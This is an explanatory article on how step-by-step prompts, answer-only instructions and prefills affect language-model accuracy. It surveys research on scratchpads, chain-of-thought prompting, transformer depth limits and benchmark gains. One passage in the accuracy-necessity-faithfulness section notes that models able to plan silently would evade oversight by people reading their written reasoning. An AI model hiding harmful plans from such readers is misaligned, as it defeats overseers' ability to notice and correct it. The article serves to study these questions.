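# Step-by-step prompts and answer-only instructions: how they change a language model's accuracy and what its output reveals

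## How a model answers with and without written steps

A large language model answers a question by generating text one small piece at a time, and the wording of the request strongly influences the form of the reply. A step-by-step prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or shows it worked examples of such reasoning. The reasoning the model then writes is called its chain of thought. An answer-only instruction asks for only the final answer. Researchers first compared the two to get more correct answers from models. They now also use the comparison to study what a model can work out without writing anything down, and how far a reader can trust the reasoning it does write.

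### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. For example, the song title "Imagine" may end in the token "gine". The model turns each input token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer computes a new vector from the one already there and those at earlier positions. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer.

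A language model produces one hidden state for each token at each layer. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama 3 70B has 80 (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024, *Hopping Too Late*). A ten-token question therefore produces 320 hidden states in the smaller model. Researchers with a copy of the model can read or alter any of them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) used one of these states while training Llama 3 8B on questions that describe a person without naming them. They picked the hidden state after layer 10 at the last token of the description (the "gine" of "the singer of the song Imagine") and trained the model to represent the unnamed person there.

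A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token. At the end of the pass, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of these tokens. Many of the experiments use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the token with the highest score. The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the input and starts the next pass. The loop runs until the model produces a marker that ends the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

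Within a pass, no layer can send results back to an earlier one, which limits what a single pass can compute. Later passes can use the hidden states at earlier positions, but each layer uses only the output of the layer below it. A result that first appears in layer 25 therefore can't reach layer 10 of a later pass through those hidden states. It can if the model writes the result down, because a written token enters the next pass at the first layer.

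A model asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" might begin by writing "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is". The name John Lennon is now part of the input, so the pass that produces the next token needs only one more fact, the same one it would need to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". If the model has to answer at once, the pass that produces the first token of "Yoko Ono" doesn't have John Lennon's name in its input.

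### One question under three prompts

The Imagine question is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts in sequence, the first of which is not stated. Biran and colleagues write each fact as a triplet of a starting item, a relation and a target. The two facts here are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). John Lennon is the bridge entity, the target of the first fact and the starting item of the second. In another example, from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), the model has to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

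For questions of this kind, the bridge entity appears in neither the question nor a bare answer, so if a reply contains it, the model has written its middle step. In some of their tests without a chain of thought, Balesni and colleagues checked that replies containing the right answer did not also contain the bridge entity.

The table sets out the three ways of putting the Imagine question to one and the same model.

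| Condition | Instruction | Opening of the reply, written by the tester | What the model typically writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | "Answer the following question step by step." | None | "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono." |
| Requested answer | "Answer the following question with a single noun phrase, without any reasoning." | None | "Yoko Ono" |
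| Forced answer | The same as for the requested answer | `\boxed{` | "Yoko Ono", then a closing brace |

Both instructions come from Balesni and colleagues, who also told the model that an answer always exists and that it should guess if in doubt. The replies in the table are correct. Without written steps, models often get such questions wrong.

A requested answer is the reply to an answer-only instruction, but the model may not follow the instruction. Asked only to name the spouse of the performer of Imagine, it may write "John Lennon performed Imagine, and his spouse was Yoko Ono", which is in effect a chain of thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still answered at length about a third of the time when told to show no working.

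To get a forced answer, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply, called a prefill, and stops the model after it adds a few words. This works because a forward pass takes in all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and the model continues from the last token. In an example from Anthropic's older developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the developer asks the company's model, Claude, about its favourite colour and begins the reply with a sentence that breaks off at "it would be green because". Claude continues from there. The guide also recommends prefilling a single opening curly bracket to get structured data without introductory remarks.

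The prefill in the table has a similar effect. `\boxed{` is a typesetting command that draws a frame around a final answer, so the answer naturally comes next. Ariel and colleagues used this prefill and limited the model to 16 further tokens, or 64 on one set of questions where some answers were long names.

The paper also prints one model's replies to a real test question in all three conditions. The question, a school math problem, is which number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing 10 by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the model wrote 218 tokens and got it right. Told to give only the final answer without any working, it still explained the rule about reciprocals, in an 84-token reply, and put 3/2 in the box. The forced answer, "10 × 3/2", took 12 tokens and was wrong.

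Requested and forced answers are both direct answers, and studies use one or the other as the baseline for a chain of thought. The gain from chain of thought is accuracy with it minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. A model that gets 80% of a test right with written steps and 65% without them has a gain of 15 points. On the fraction problem, the model was right with a chain of thought and with a requested answer, but wrong with a forced one. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the study explains how it obtained its direct answers.

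### Reasoning models

All of this assumes that the model starts its answer as soon as the reply begins, which many current models don't do. Developers train these models, called reasoning models, to produce a long chain of thought by default, often hidden from the user. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models can use a few hundred reasoning tokens on a simple problem and tens of thousands on a complex one. The user can't read these tokens but pays for them, and they take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once.

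Claude's replies have a similar structure. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, describes a "thinking" block that precedes the "text" block with the answer. In its sample request, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block reaches 21 after three divisions with remainder, and the text block then contains an explanation of the method. A separate model writes the thinking block as a summary of the original reasoning. No setting returns the original, and many of the newer models return an empty block unless the developer asks for the summary.

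The hidden channel is ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) shows this with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose raw output anyone can inspect. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, reasons there in plain words, and then writes another marker that opens the "final" channel for the answer. A small program reads the markers and sends the two stretches of text to different places. The model produces both by the same loop of forward passes, and later passes can use a name written in the analysis channel just as if it were in the visible reply.

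A short visible reply from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model answered directly. The user may see only "Yoko Ono" when the model has already written "John Lennon" several times in its hidden reasoning. Developers cannot prevent this hidden reasoning in some models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept requests to turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI, and neither do Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic. Developers also cannot bypass Claude's reasoning by writing the start of its reply, known as prefill, because Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilled replies.

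A reasoning model does not always reason before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says in the documentation for its testing software that GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts, even at high effort settings. With OpenAI's models, testers can check whether this happened, because each response includes a count of the reasoning tokens used.

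### Accuracy, necessity and faithfulness

Researchers use these prompts to study three different questions.

- **Do written steps raise accuracy?** This is a matter of counting correct answers with and without them. It has a practical side, since every written token costs time and money.
- **Could the model have done without them?** Here the subject is latent reasoning, in which the model combines facts or steps internally and does not write the intermediate results. Balesni and colleagues study it because of its bearing on oversight. If models can carry out complex plans only by writing out the steps, then people who read those steps have a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. If models can do the same work silently, the text is a much poorer safeguard.
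- **Do the steps report how the model reached its answer?** Faithful reasoning is written reasoning that states the factors and steps that in fact produced the answer. A chain of thought can be correct in every line and still not be faithful.

Suppose a model answers "Yoko Ono" in all three conditions. Written steps did not raise accuracy on this question, and the forced answer shows that the model did not need to write "John Lennon" first. The model may not have identified John Lennon internally either, because texts about the song mention Yoko Ono often enough that it could have learned to connect the two directly. Biran and colleagues test for such shortcuts with incomplete prompts such as "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still produces "Yoko Ono", they discard the question, because the right answer is then not evidence that the model combined two facts.

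The correct answers also don't show whether the step-by-step reply was faithful. The sentence about John Lennon is true, but it would read the same whether the model used the name to find the answer or had computed the answer before writing its first word. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's hidden states.

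If the step-by-step reply is right and the forced answer is wrong, the written steps helped in that case. The model may still be able to answer without them, because the prefill and the early cut-off can themselves disturb a reply, as Ariel and colleagues point out. In their fraction problem, the forced answer, "10 × 3/2", contained the right multiplier and was wrong only because the model wrote out the whole multiplication instead of the multiplier alone.

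## The first step-by-step prompts and why written steps can help

Researchers began to ask models for written steps because the models were bad at arithmetic and at running programs. In 2021 a large model could write a short program and then fail to predict its output, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed these failures partly to how researchers posed the tasks. A model that has to answer in one forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend more computation on a harder problem. They kept the model as it was and changed the task to let the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering.

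### Scratchpads

Their models learned to use the scratchpad through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. For addition, the training set had 100,000 problems with numbers of one to eight digits. In the scratchpad version of 29 + 57, the written steps add 9 and 7 to get 6 with a carry of 1, then add 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, before giving the answer, 86. For the comparison models, the training text gave only the problems and their answers. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while the comparison models failed even at a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the largest size in the test. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training set, the scratchpad models got steadily better with size, and the comparison models failed completely.

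Writing out the steps also helped models evaluate polynomials. An 8-billion-parameter model got 31.8% right when it was fine-tuned to answer directly and 50.7% when it was fine-tuned to work out each term first. A 137-billion-parameter model that was given four examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning improved from 8.8% to 20.1%.

Running Python programs was harder, and on real programs written steps helped only after the model had plenty of practice at writing them correctly. The scratchpad held a trace, which lists each line as the program executes it and the value of every variable afterwards. After training on 374 programming problems, the model that answered directly got 10.3% of the test programs right, and the model that wrote traces got 5.1%. A program counted as right only if the model gave the correct output for all three test inputs. When the researchers added about 17,000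 programs that the model itself had generated, the model that wrote traces got 17.3% right and the one that answered directly got 5.1%. With still more training data, the model that wrote traces reached 26.6%.

A scratchpad model also gets more information in training, because it learns from every intermediate result as well as the answer. To test whether this explained the advantage, Nye and colleagues took addition models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never used a scratchpad. For addition, the gain therefore seems to come from writing the steps while answering rather than from the extra information in training.

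### Worked examples and a single sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got language models to write out their steps without further training. They used few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples for the model to imitate. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first works out that the two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The team wrote eight chain-of-thought examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five math tests. With the standard prompt, the model answered directly because it imitated the examples, since no instruction told it to leave out its working.

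The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% with the standard prompt to 56.9% with the worked examples. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%. PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt on problems with a single operation, but rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems. Small models improved little or got worse. A version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and the team noticed that small models tended to write fluent reasoning that made no sense.

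To see what went wrong in larger models, the team read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, to a wrong answer. Nearly half were correct except for a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Redoing the arithmetic with a calculator raised LaMDA's score only from 14.3% to 17.8%, so most of its wrong answers had other causes.

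Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples too. They began each answer with "Let's think step by step" as a prefill and let the model continue. They then fed the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number the model wrote as its answer. For the direct-answer baseline, they used only the second phrase. This is close to a forced answer, because they wrote its opening and ignored everything after the first number.

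The table gives the accuracy that Kojima and colleagues measured for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, under each of four prompts.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct answer, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding one sentence raised accuracy far more than giving eight examples with bare answers. PaLM gained about as much from the sentence, going from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Only openings that encouraged reasoning helped, though. Of the 16 that the team tried on MultiArith, "Let's think" alone got 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" got 15.5%, slightly worse than no opening.

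The direct baseline was also sensitive to wording, and on some tests the wording decides whether steps produce a gain. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. With the first choice of answer phrase, the model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with steps. When the team used the plainer "The answer is" instead, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, so a 42-point gain became a 2-point loss. A score of 12.7% is far below chance, so many of the direct replies probably did not contain a yes or no where the scoring program looked for one. The math results hold up much better. With the plainer phrase, steps still raised the MultiArith score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

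### Three controls

A chain of thought is longer than a bare answer, often contains an equation, and includes facts about the subject. Wei and colleagues tested which of these differences matters by changing the worked examples so that the model would write something other than a chain of thought. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K and on three sets of mostly shorter math problems.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
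|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

An **equation-only** prompt tests whether the model just needs to write down the equation before solving it, without the sentences of reasoning. The equation alone did not help on GSM8K, which suggests that it is not enough for problems with more complicated wording. On shorter problems, it brought 5.8 of the 6.5 points gained on ASDiv and about half of the gain on MAWPS. An equation is also a written step, so these results suggest that a short chain of thought is often enough.

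The paper's example is a problem in which Mike scores 4 points at ping pong in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The correct total is 9. Using only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. Wei and colleagues correctly present this as a failure to turn the story into an equation, since the 20 stands for minutes. But the expression happens to equal 9, so LaMDA also miscalculated it.

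More tokens mean more forward passes, and the extra computation might help whatever the tokens are. A control experiment tested this by having the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at or slightly below the baseline. The test was limited because the dots matched the length of the equation, not of the whole chain of thought. In the tennis-ball example, the reasoning has almost 90 characters and the equation "5 + 6 = 11" has ten. The models also had not been trained to use dots, and later experiments found conditions in which meaningless tokens do help. The control shows only that a modest number of extra passes did not improve accuracy for LaMDA and PaLM.

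Worked examples that gave the reasoning after the answer did not improve accuracy on math. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, they raised LaMDA's accuracy from 59.5% to 63.0%, compared with 85.8% when the reasoning came first. If worked examples helped only by calling up relevant knowledge from the model's training, they should help in either order, because the prompt contains the same reasoning. This suggests that reading the examples is not enough. The model's own sentences about the new question might still call up useful facts, but this test can't show whether they do, because the model writes them after it has answered.

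Together, the controls make it likely that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come before the answer. The controls don't show what the content does.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

One explanation is that written steps let a model do more work in sequence. A model with 32 layers can perform at most 32 successive stages of work between reading the question and producing the first token of its answer. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can then process that result through all 32 layers.

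Suppose five objects, A to E, are in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes six swaps. Which object ends up in position 2?

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B A E D C |
| Positions 3 and 4 | B A D E C |
| Positions 1 and 3 | D A B E C |

The answer is A. A model that writes out the right-hand column repeats one easy operation. For each new letter, it looks at the last arrangement and the next swap, then copies the letter from the same position or, if the swap involves that position, from the other position in the swap. A list of 1,000 swaps requires writing 5,000 letters, but each pass does about as much work as it would for a short list.

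A model that answers at once has to process the whole list in one pass. If it handled one swap per layer, a 32-layer model would run out of layers at the 33rd swap. Combining swaps would be faster, because any two consecutive swaps make a single rearrangement that doesn't depend on the objects. For example, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 moves the object in position 3 to position 1, the one in 5 to position 3 and the one in 1 to position 5. A model could combine the six swaps into three rearrangements in parallel, then those three into two, and the two into one. Six swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

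*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this problem on small transformers, the type of layered network behind today's language models, trained from scratch. Each item on the list could rearrange all five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one object in five. Models that wrote each arrangement solved the task once they had more than a small number of layers. A third group learned to predict the intermediate arrangements during training but could not write them down before answering, and it did not solve the task well either. As in the addition experiment, extra information in training did not replace steps written while answering.

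### What mathematicians have proved about written steps

The swaps example suggests a limit, but a cleverer method might need fewer rounds. To study such limits, theorists compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute one output from their inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the final output, which is the number of operations that must happen in sequence. The results involve three classes of problems. In each class, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

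- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which check whether at least half of their inputs are on. With these, a circuit of fixed depth can count.
- **NC¹** allows at most two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds do in the swaps example.

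TC⁰ includes every problem in AC⁰, and NC¹ includes every problem in TC⁰. Tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates that solved it could be turned into one that solves any other problem in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a transformer gains as the number of written steps increases. Earlier proofs had placed transformers without any steps inside TC⁰, and nearly all known results still do, according to an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

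- **Logarithmic.** A few more steps each time the input doubles add little. The model can solve at most the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a similarly small working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.
- **Linear.** With a number of steps proportional to the input, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Tracking five objects is a job for such a machine, with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements.
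- **Polynomial.** If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

These proofs assume that the numbers inside the model have slightly more digits when the input is longer, enough to record a position in the text. The positive results also assume a small change to how layers rescale their inputs, and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier positions. Idealized attention gives equal weight to some positions and none to the others. The positive results show that suitable model weights exist, but not that training would find them.

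Li and colleagues assume instead that the numbers keep the same precision however long the input gets, as they do in real models. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, and a logarithmic number of steps does not change this. But with T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof constructs a transformer that, at each step, looks up the values of one gate's inputs, computes the output and writes it down. This works however deep the circuit is, but may require a different model for each input length.

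For fixed-precision models that answer at once, the limit rests on no unproved assumption. Mathematicians have shown that some simple problems lie outside AC⁰, including deciding whether a count is odd or even. Wei and colleagues had used a version of this problem, asking whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. No transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can answer this at once for every length of list. If precision can grow with the input, the coin result no longer holds, because majority gates are enough for counting. The limit on tracking five objects then depends on NC¹ being larger than TC⁰, which theorists widely believed but had not proved when the two papers appeared. If the two classes turned out to be equal, a transformer with growing precision could in principle track five objects through a list of any length without writing anything.

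### Why short questions can still fit in one pass

All of these limits concern inputs that grow without end. A model of any fixed depth fails once the list is long enough, but the proofs don't show that this happens at the lengths of questions people actually ask. In the swaps example, if each round of combining took eight layers, a 32-layer model could do four rounds, enough for 16 swaps. If each round took one layer, the same model could in principle handle about four billion swaps.

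*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after each item solved every length. Models without written steps were accurate on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, and those with more layers collapsed at greater lengths. The paper also points out that the usual proofs are about getting every possible input right, and a model can fall short of that standard while still answering nearly all inputs correctly. Nye and colleagues (2021) had raised a related doubt, that a large enough model may in effect have memorized the solutions for all inputs up to a certain size.

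The Imagine question needs only two facts, so finding John Lennon and then Yoko Ono in one pass is well within the limits the theorems set for a model with 32 layers. If the model gets such a question wrong without written steps, the cause must be what it learned or where in the network it stores the two facts.

The same goes for many of the early gains. The ping-pong problem takes two calculations. In one of Kojima and colleagues' tests, the model had to track three shuffled objects, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy from 31.3% to 52.4%. With only three objects, this problem is in TC⁰ however long the list of swaps gets, so the limit on depth can't fully explain why written steps helped.

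Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) offer another reason in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They argue that worked examples show the model how to break a task into smaller ones it mastered in training, and that explanations based on depth leave out the model's uncertainty about which task the prompt sets. A result from Kojima and colleagues fits this well. Their model scored 88.2% on MultiArith when the worked examples came from arithmetic, but only 27.0% when they came from a multiple-choice test of common sense.

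However, showing the model how to break a problem into smaller tasks isn't enough. In the control with the reasoning after the answer, the examples broke each problem down in the same way, but math scores barely changed. The model had to write the smaller results before the answer. For a problem with two calculations, this may be due less to a shortage of layers than to the training text, which probably contains each calculation many times but far fewer cases where someone does both and writes only the final result.

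## Which questions gain from written steps

The first step-by-step experiments dealt mostly with arithmetic and other problems that have a definite procedure. Their success led researchers to ask for written steps on many other kinds of question, from reading comprehension to essay grading. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that written steps improved accuracy a lot on math, logic and symbol manipulation, but very little elsewhere. They tested models from before reasoning models became common, so the sizes of the gains may not hold for current ones.

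### 1,218 published comparisons

Sprague and colleagues began with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 110 compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 comparisons. The team sorted the comparisons by type of task and averaged the gains for each type.

| Type of task | Examples | Mean gain from chain of thought |
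|---|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | Sorting words, finding the shortest path in a network | 14.2 points |
| Math | School problems, advanced mathematics, physics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | Syllogisms, logic puzzles | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | Common sense, general knowledge, reading | 0.7 points |

In the last row, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In the other three rows combined, it was 56.9% with and 45.5% without.

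Researchers tend to report a method on tasks where it works, which would inflate the published gains, so the true gain may be even smaller than 0.7 points. But published comparisons may also understate the gain, because in 16 of 20 that Ariel and colleagues checked, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

Some tasks outside math and logic also showed large gains, but several of these contain a hidden calculation. One is a navigation test that can be solved by counting steps. Another is a set of moral questions in which the model has to make two independent judgments and combine them. Such a calculation doesn't explain the gains on a few other tasks, including one in which the model states how confident it is.

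### New tests on 14 models

The team then ran its own comparison of the two kinds of prompt, using 14 models and 20 sets of questions. The direct prompts told the model to answer immediately, and the researchers checked that the answer came early in the reply on average. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school math problems from the earlier experiments, and 41.6 points on MATH, a harder set. On common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the two kinds of prompt gave nearly the same accuracy.

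According to Sprague and colleagues, the two groups differ in whether a question translates naturally into an agreed formal system. "12 × 4" is already written in one. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, but no standard notation exists for working it out.

Small gains can also be due to chance, so the team tested whether the gains on the 13 question sets covering knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning were statistically significant. Written steps brought a significant gain in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a question set. Nearly half of those 59 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, which are multiple-choice exams covering dozens of subjects.

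To find out why, the researchers split the exam questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. A chemistry question with no equation in it still goes in the equals-sign group if the model writes one while solving it, so a user can't always tell which group a question belongs to before the model replies.

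MuSiQue is a set of questions that need several facts in sequence, like the question about the performer of "Imagine". Written steps produced no overall gain on these questions across the 14 models. MuSiQue supplies passages that contain the facts, so the result may be different when a model has to recall them from training.

### Setting up a problem and working it out

Solving a math problem takes a plan and then the execution of that plan. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. Sprague and colleagues tested which of the two stages written steps improve. They had models write the plan as a short Python program, or as logical formulas for logic problems, and then finish in one of three ways:

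- The model gave the answer straight after the plan.
- The model worked through the plan step by step.
- Ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter, ran the plan.

For many models and question sets, the plan alone brought less than half the improvement over a direct answer. For good results, the model also had to track intermediate values in writing, especially in math. Software usually did better still, even though the researchers counted a program that would not run as wrong, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions. They call a chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

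This agrees with the earlier control in which LaMDA wrote only an equation before its answer and did no better on GSM8K. But a calculator barely helped LaMDA, which misunderstood many of the problems. The newer models seem to plan solutions well enough that carrying out the steps is now the larger obstacle.

The split also helps explain the weak results on common sense, where there is little to execute. StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, falls in between. Its questions take several steps, but each is easy. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on it.

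### Several direct answers for the price of one chain of thought

A chain of thought takes far more computation than a direct answer because it is longer. Sprague and colleagues therefore do not count the 0.7-point gain outside math and logic as a success for written steps. They argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same computation, for example by asking for the direct answer under several prompts and combining the results.

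The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. If a model is right 60% of the time when it answers a yes-or-no question directly, the majority of five independent tries will be right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be the final one, so it helps only on questions where that answer is correct.

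There is little direct evidence on how far this would narrow the gap. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models were trained from scratch to play CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. A vote over many direct solutions was about as accurate as a single try. The paper adds that voting suits ordinary language models better, because different lines of reasoning can arrive at the same final answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies using equal compute and found that a vote over several chains of thought was hard to beat. The alternatives were mainly other ways of reasoning, so this does not settle how direct answers would do with the same compute.

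The objection is strongest where the gain is small. It is much less convincing for the large gains in math, because several tries add computation in parallel rather than in sequence. Each try still has to get from the question to the start of its answer in one pass through the layers, and none can use another's result. Voting could match the 61-point gain from "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith only if the right answer was already the model's most common guess on most of the problems it got wrong.

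### The same questions 25 times

Asking a question once also hides how consistent a model is. For the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked every question 25 times under each prompt. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt ended with "Think step by step", and the other told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking".

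The report gives average accuracy and also counts the questions a model got right in at least 51%, at least 90% or all of the 25 trials. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answering directly gets one question right 25 times and another 5 times, for an average of 60%. With written steps, it gets the first right 24 times and the second 15 times. The average rises to 78% and both questions pass the 51% threshold, but the number answered correctly in every trial falls from one to zero.

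The five non-reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Average accuracy rose by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest rise, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. The share of questions answered correctly on every attempt rose only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1 points. It did not change significantly for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models. The drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions.

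Meincke and colleagues conclude that written steps help with hard questions but cause occasional errors on ones the model would otherwise get right. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of meeting the perfect-record threshold of 25 correct answers in a row, so rare mistakes can cause a large drop on this measure. Those mistakes matter if a user needs a correct answer every time, but matter little otherwise.

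Meincke and colleagues also tested models with no instruction about reasoning and no required format. The models usually wrote a short chain of thought anyway, and for those that did, asking for steps had little effect. Much of the measured gain from asking for steps therefore comes from the answer-only instruction lowering accuracy, and a user who simply asks the question may already get most of the benefit.

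Three reasoning models gained even less from the request. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its score also fell by 13.1 points at the 100% threshold and 7.1 at the 90% threshold. The experiment mostly compared these models' usual reasoning with the same reasoning plus a request for more, so the figures do not show that reasoning is useless to them.

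Asking for written steps made the ordinary models 35% to 600% slower, adding 5 to 15 seconds per question. It made the reasoning models 20% to 80% slower, adding 10 to 20 seconds. Asking for steps also used more tokens.

### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

The Wharton results include some losses but do not show which kinds of question step-by-step prompts make worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions in psychology. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and adapted them for language models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model tested on all six.

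| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing strings from an artificial grammar | Accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching a face | Accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels with exceptions | Rounds needed | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Accuracy | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Accuracy | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment, clearest cases | Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

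In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings broke the rules by a single letter, so guessing would score 50%. Of the eight models that answered both directly and with written steps, seven did worse with written steps. GPT-4o dropped from 94.0% to 62.5% on 440 problems. Most of the others lost between 2 and 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drop. The paper also reports a gap of 36.3 points, but this compares the reasoning model o1-preview with direct answers from GPT-4o, so part of the gap may be a difference between the models.

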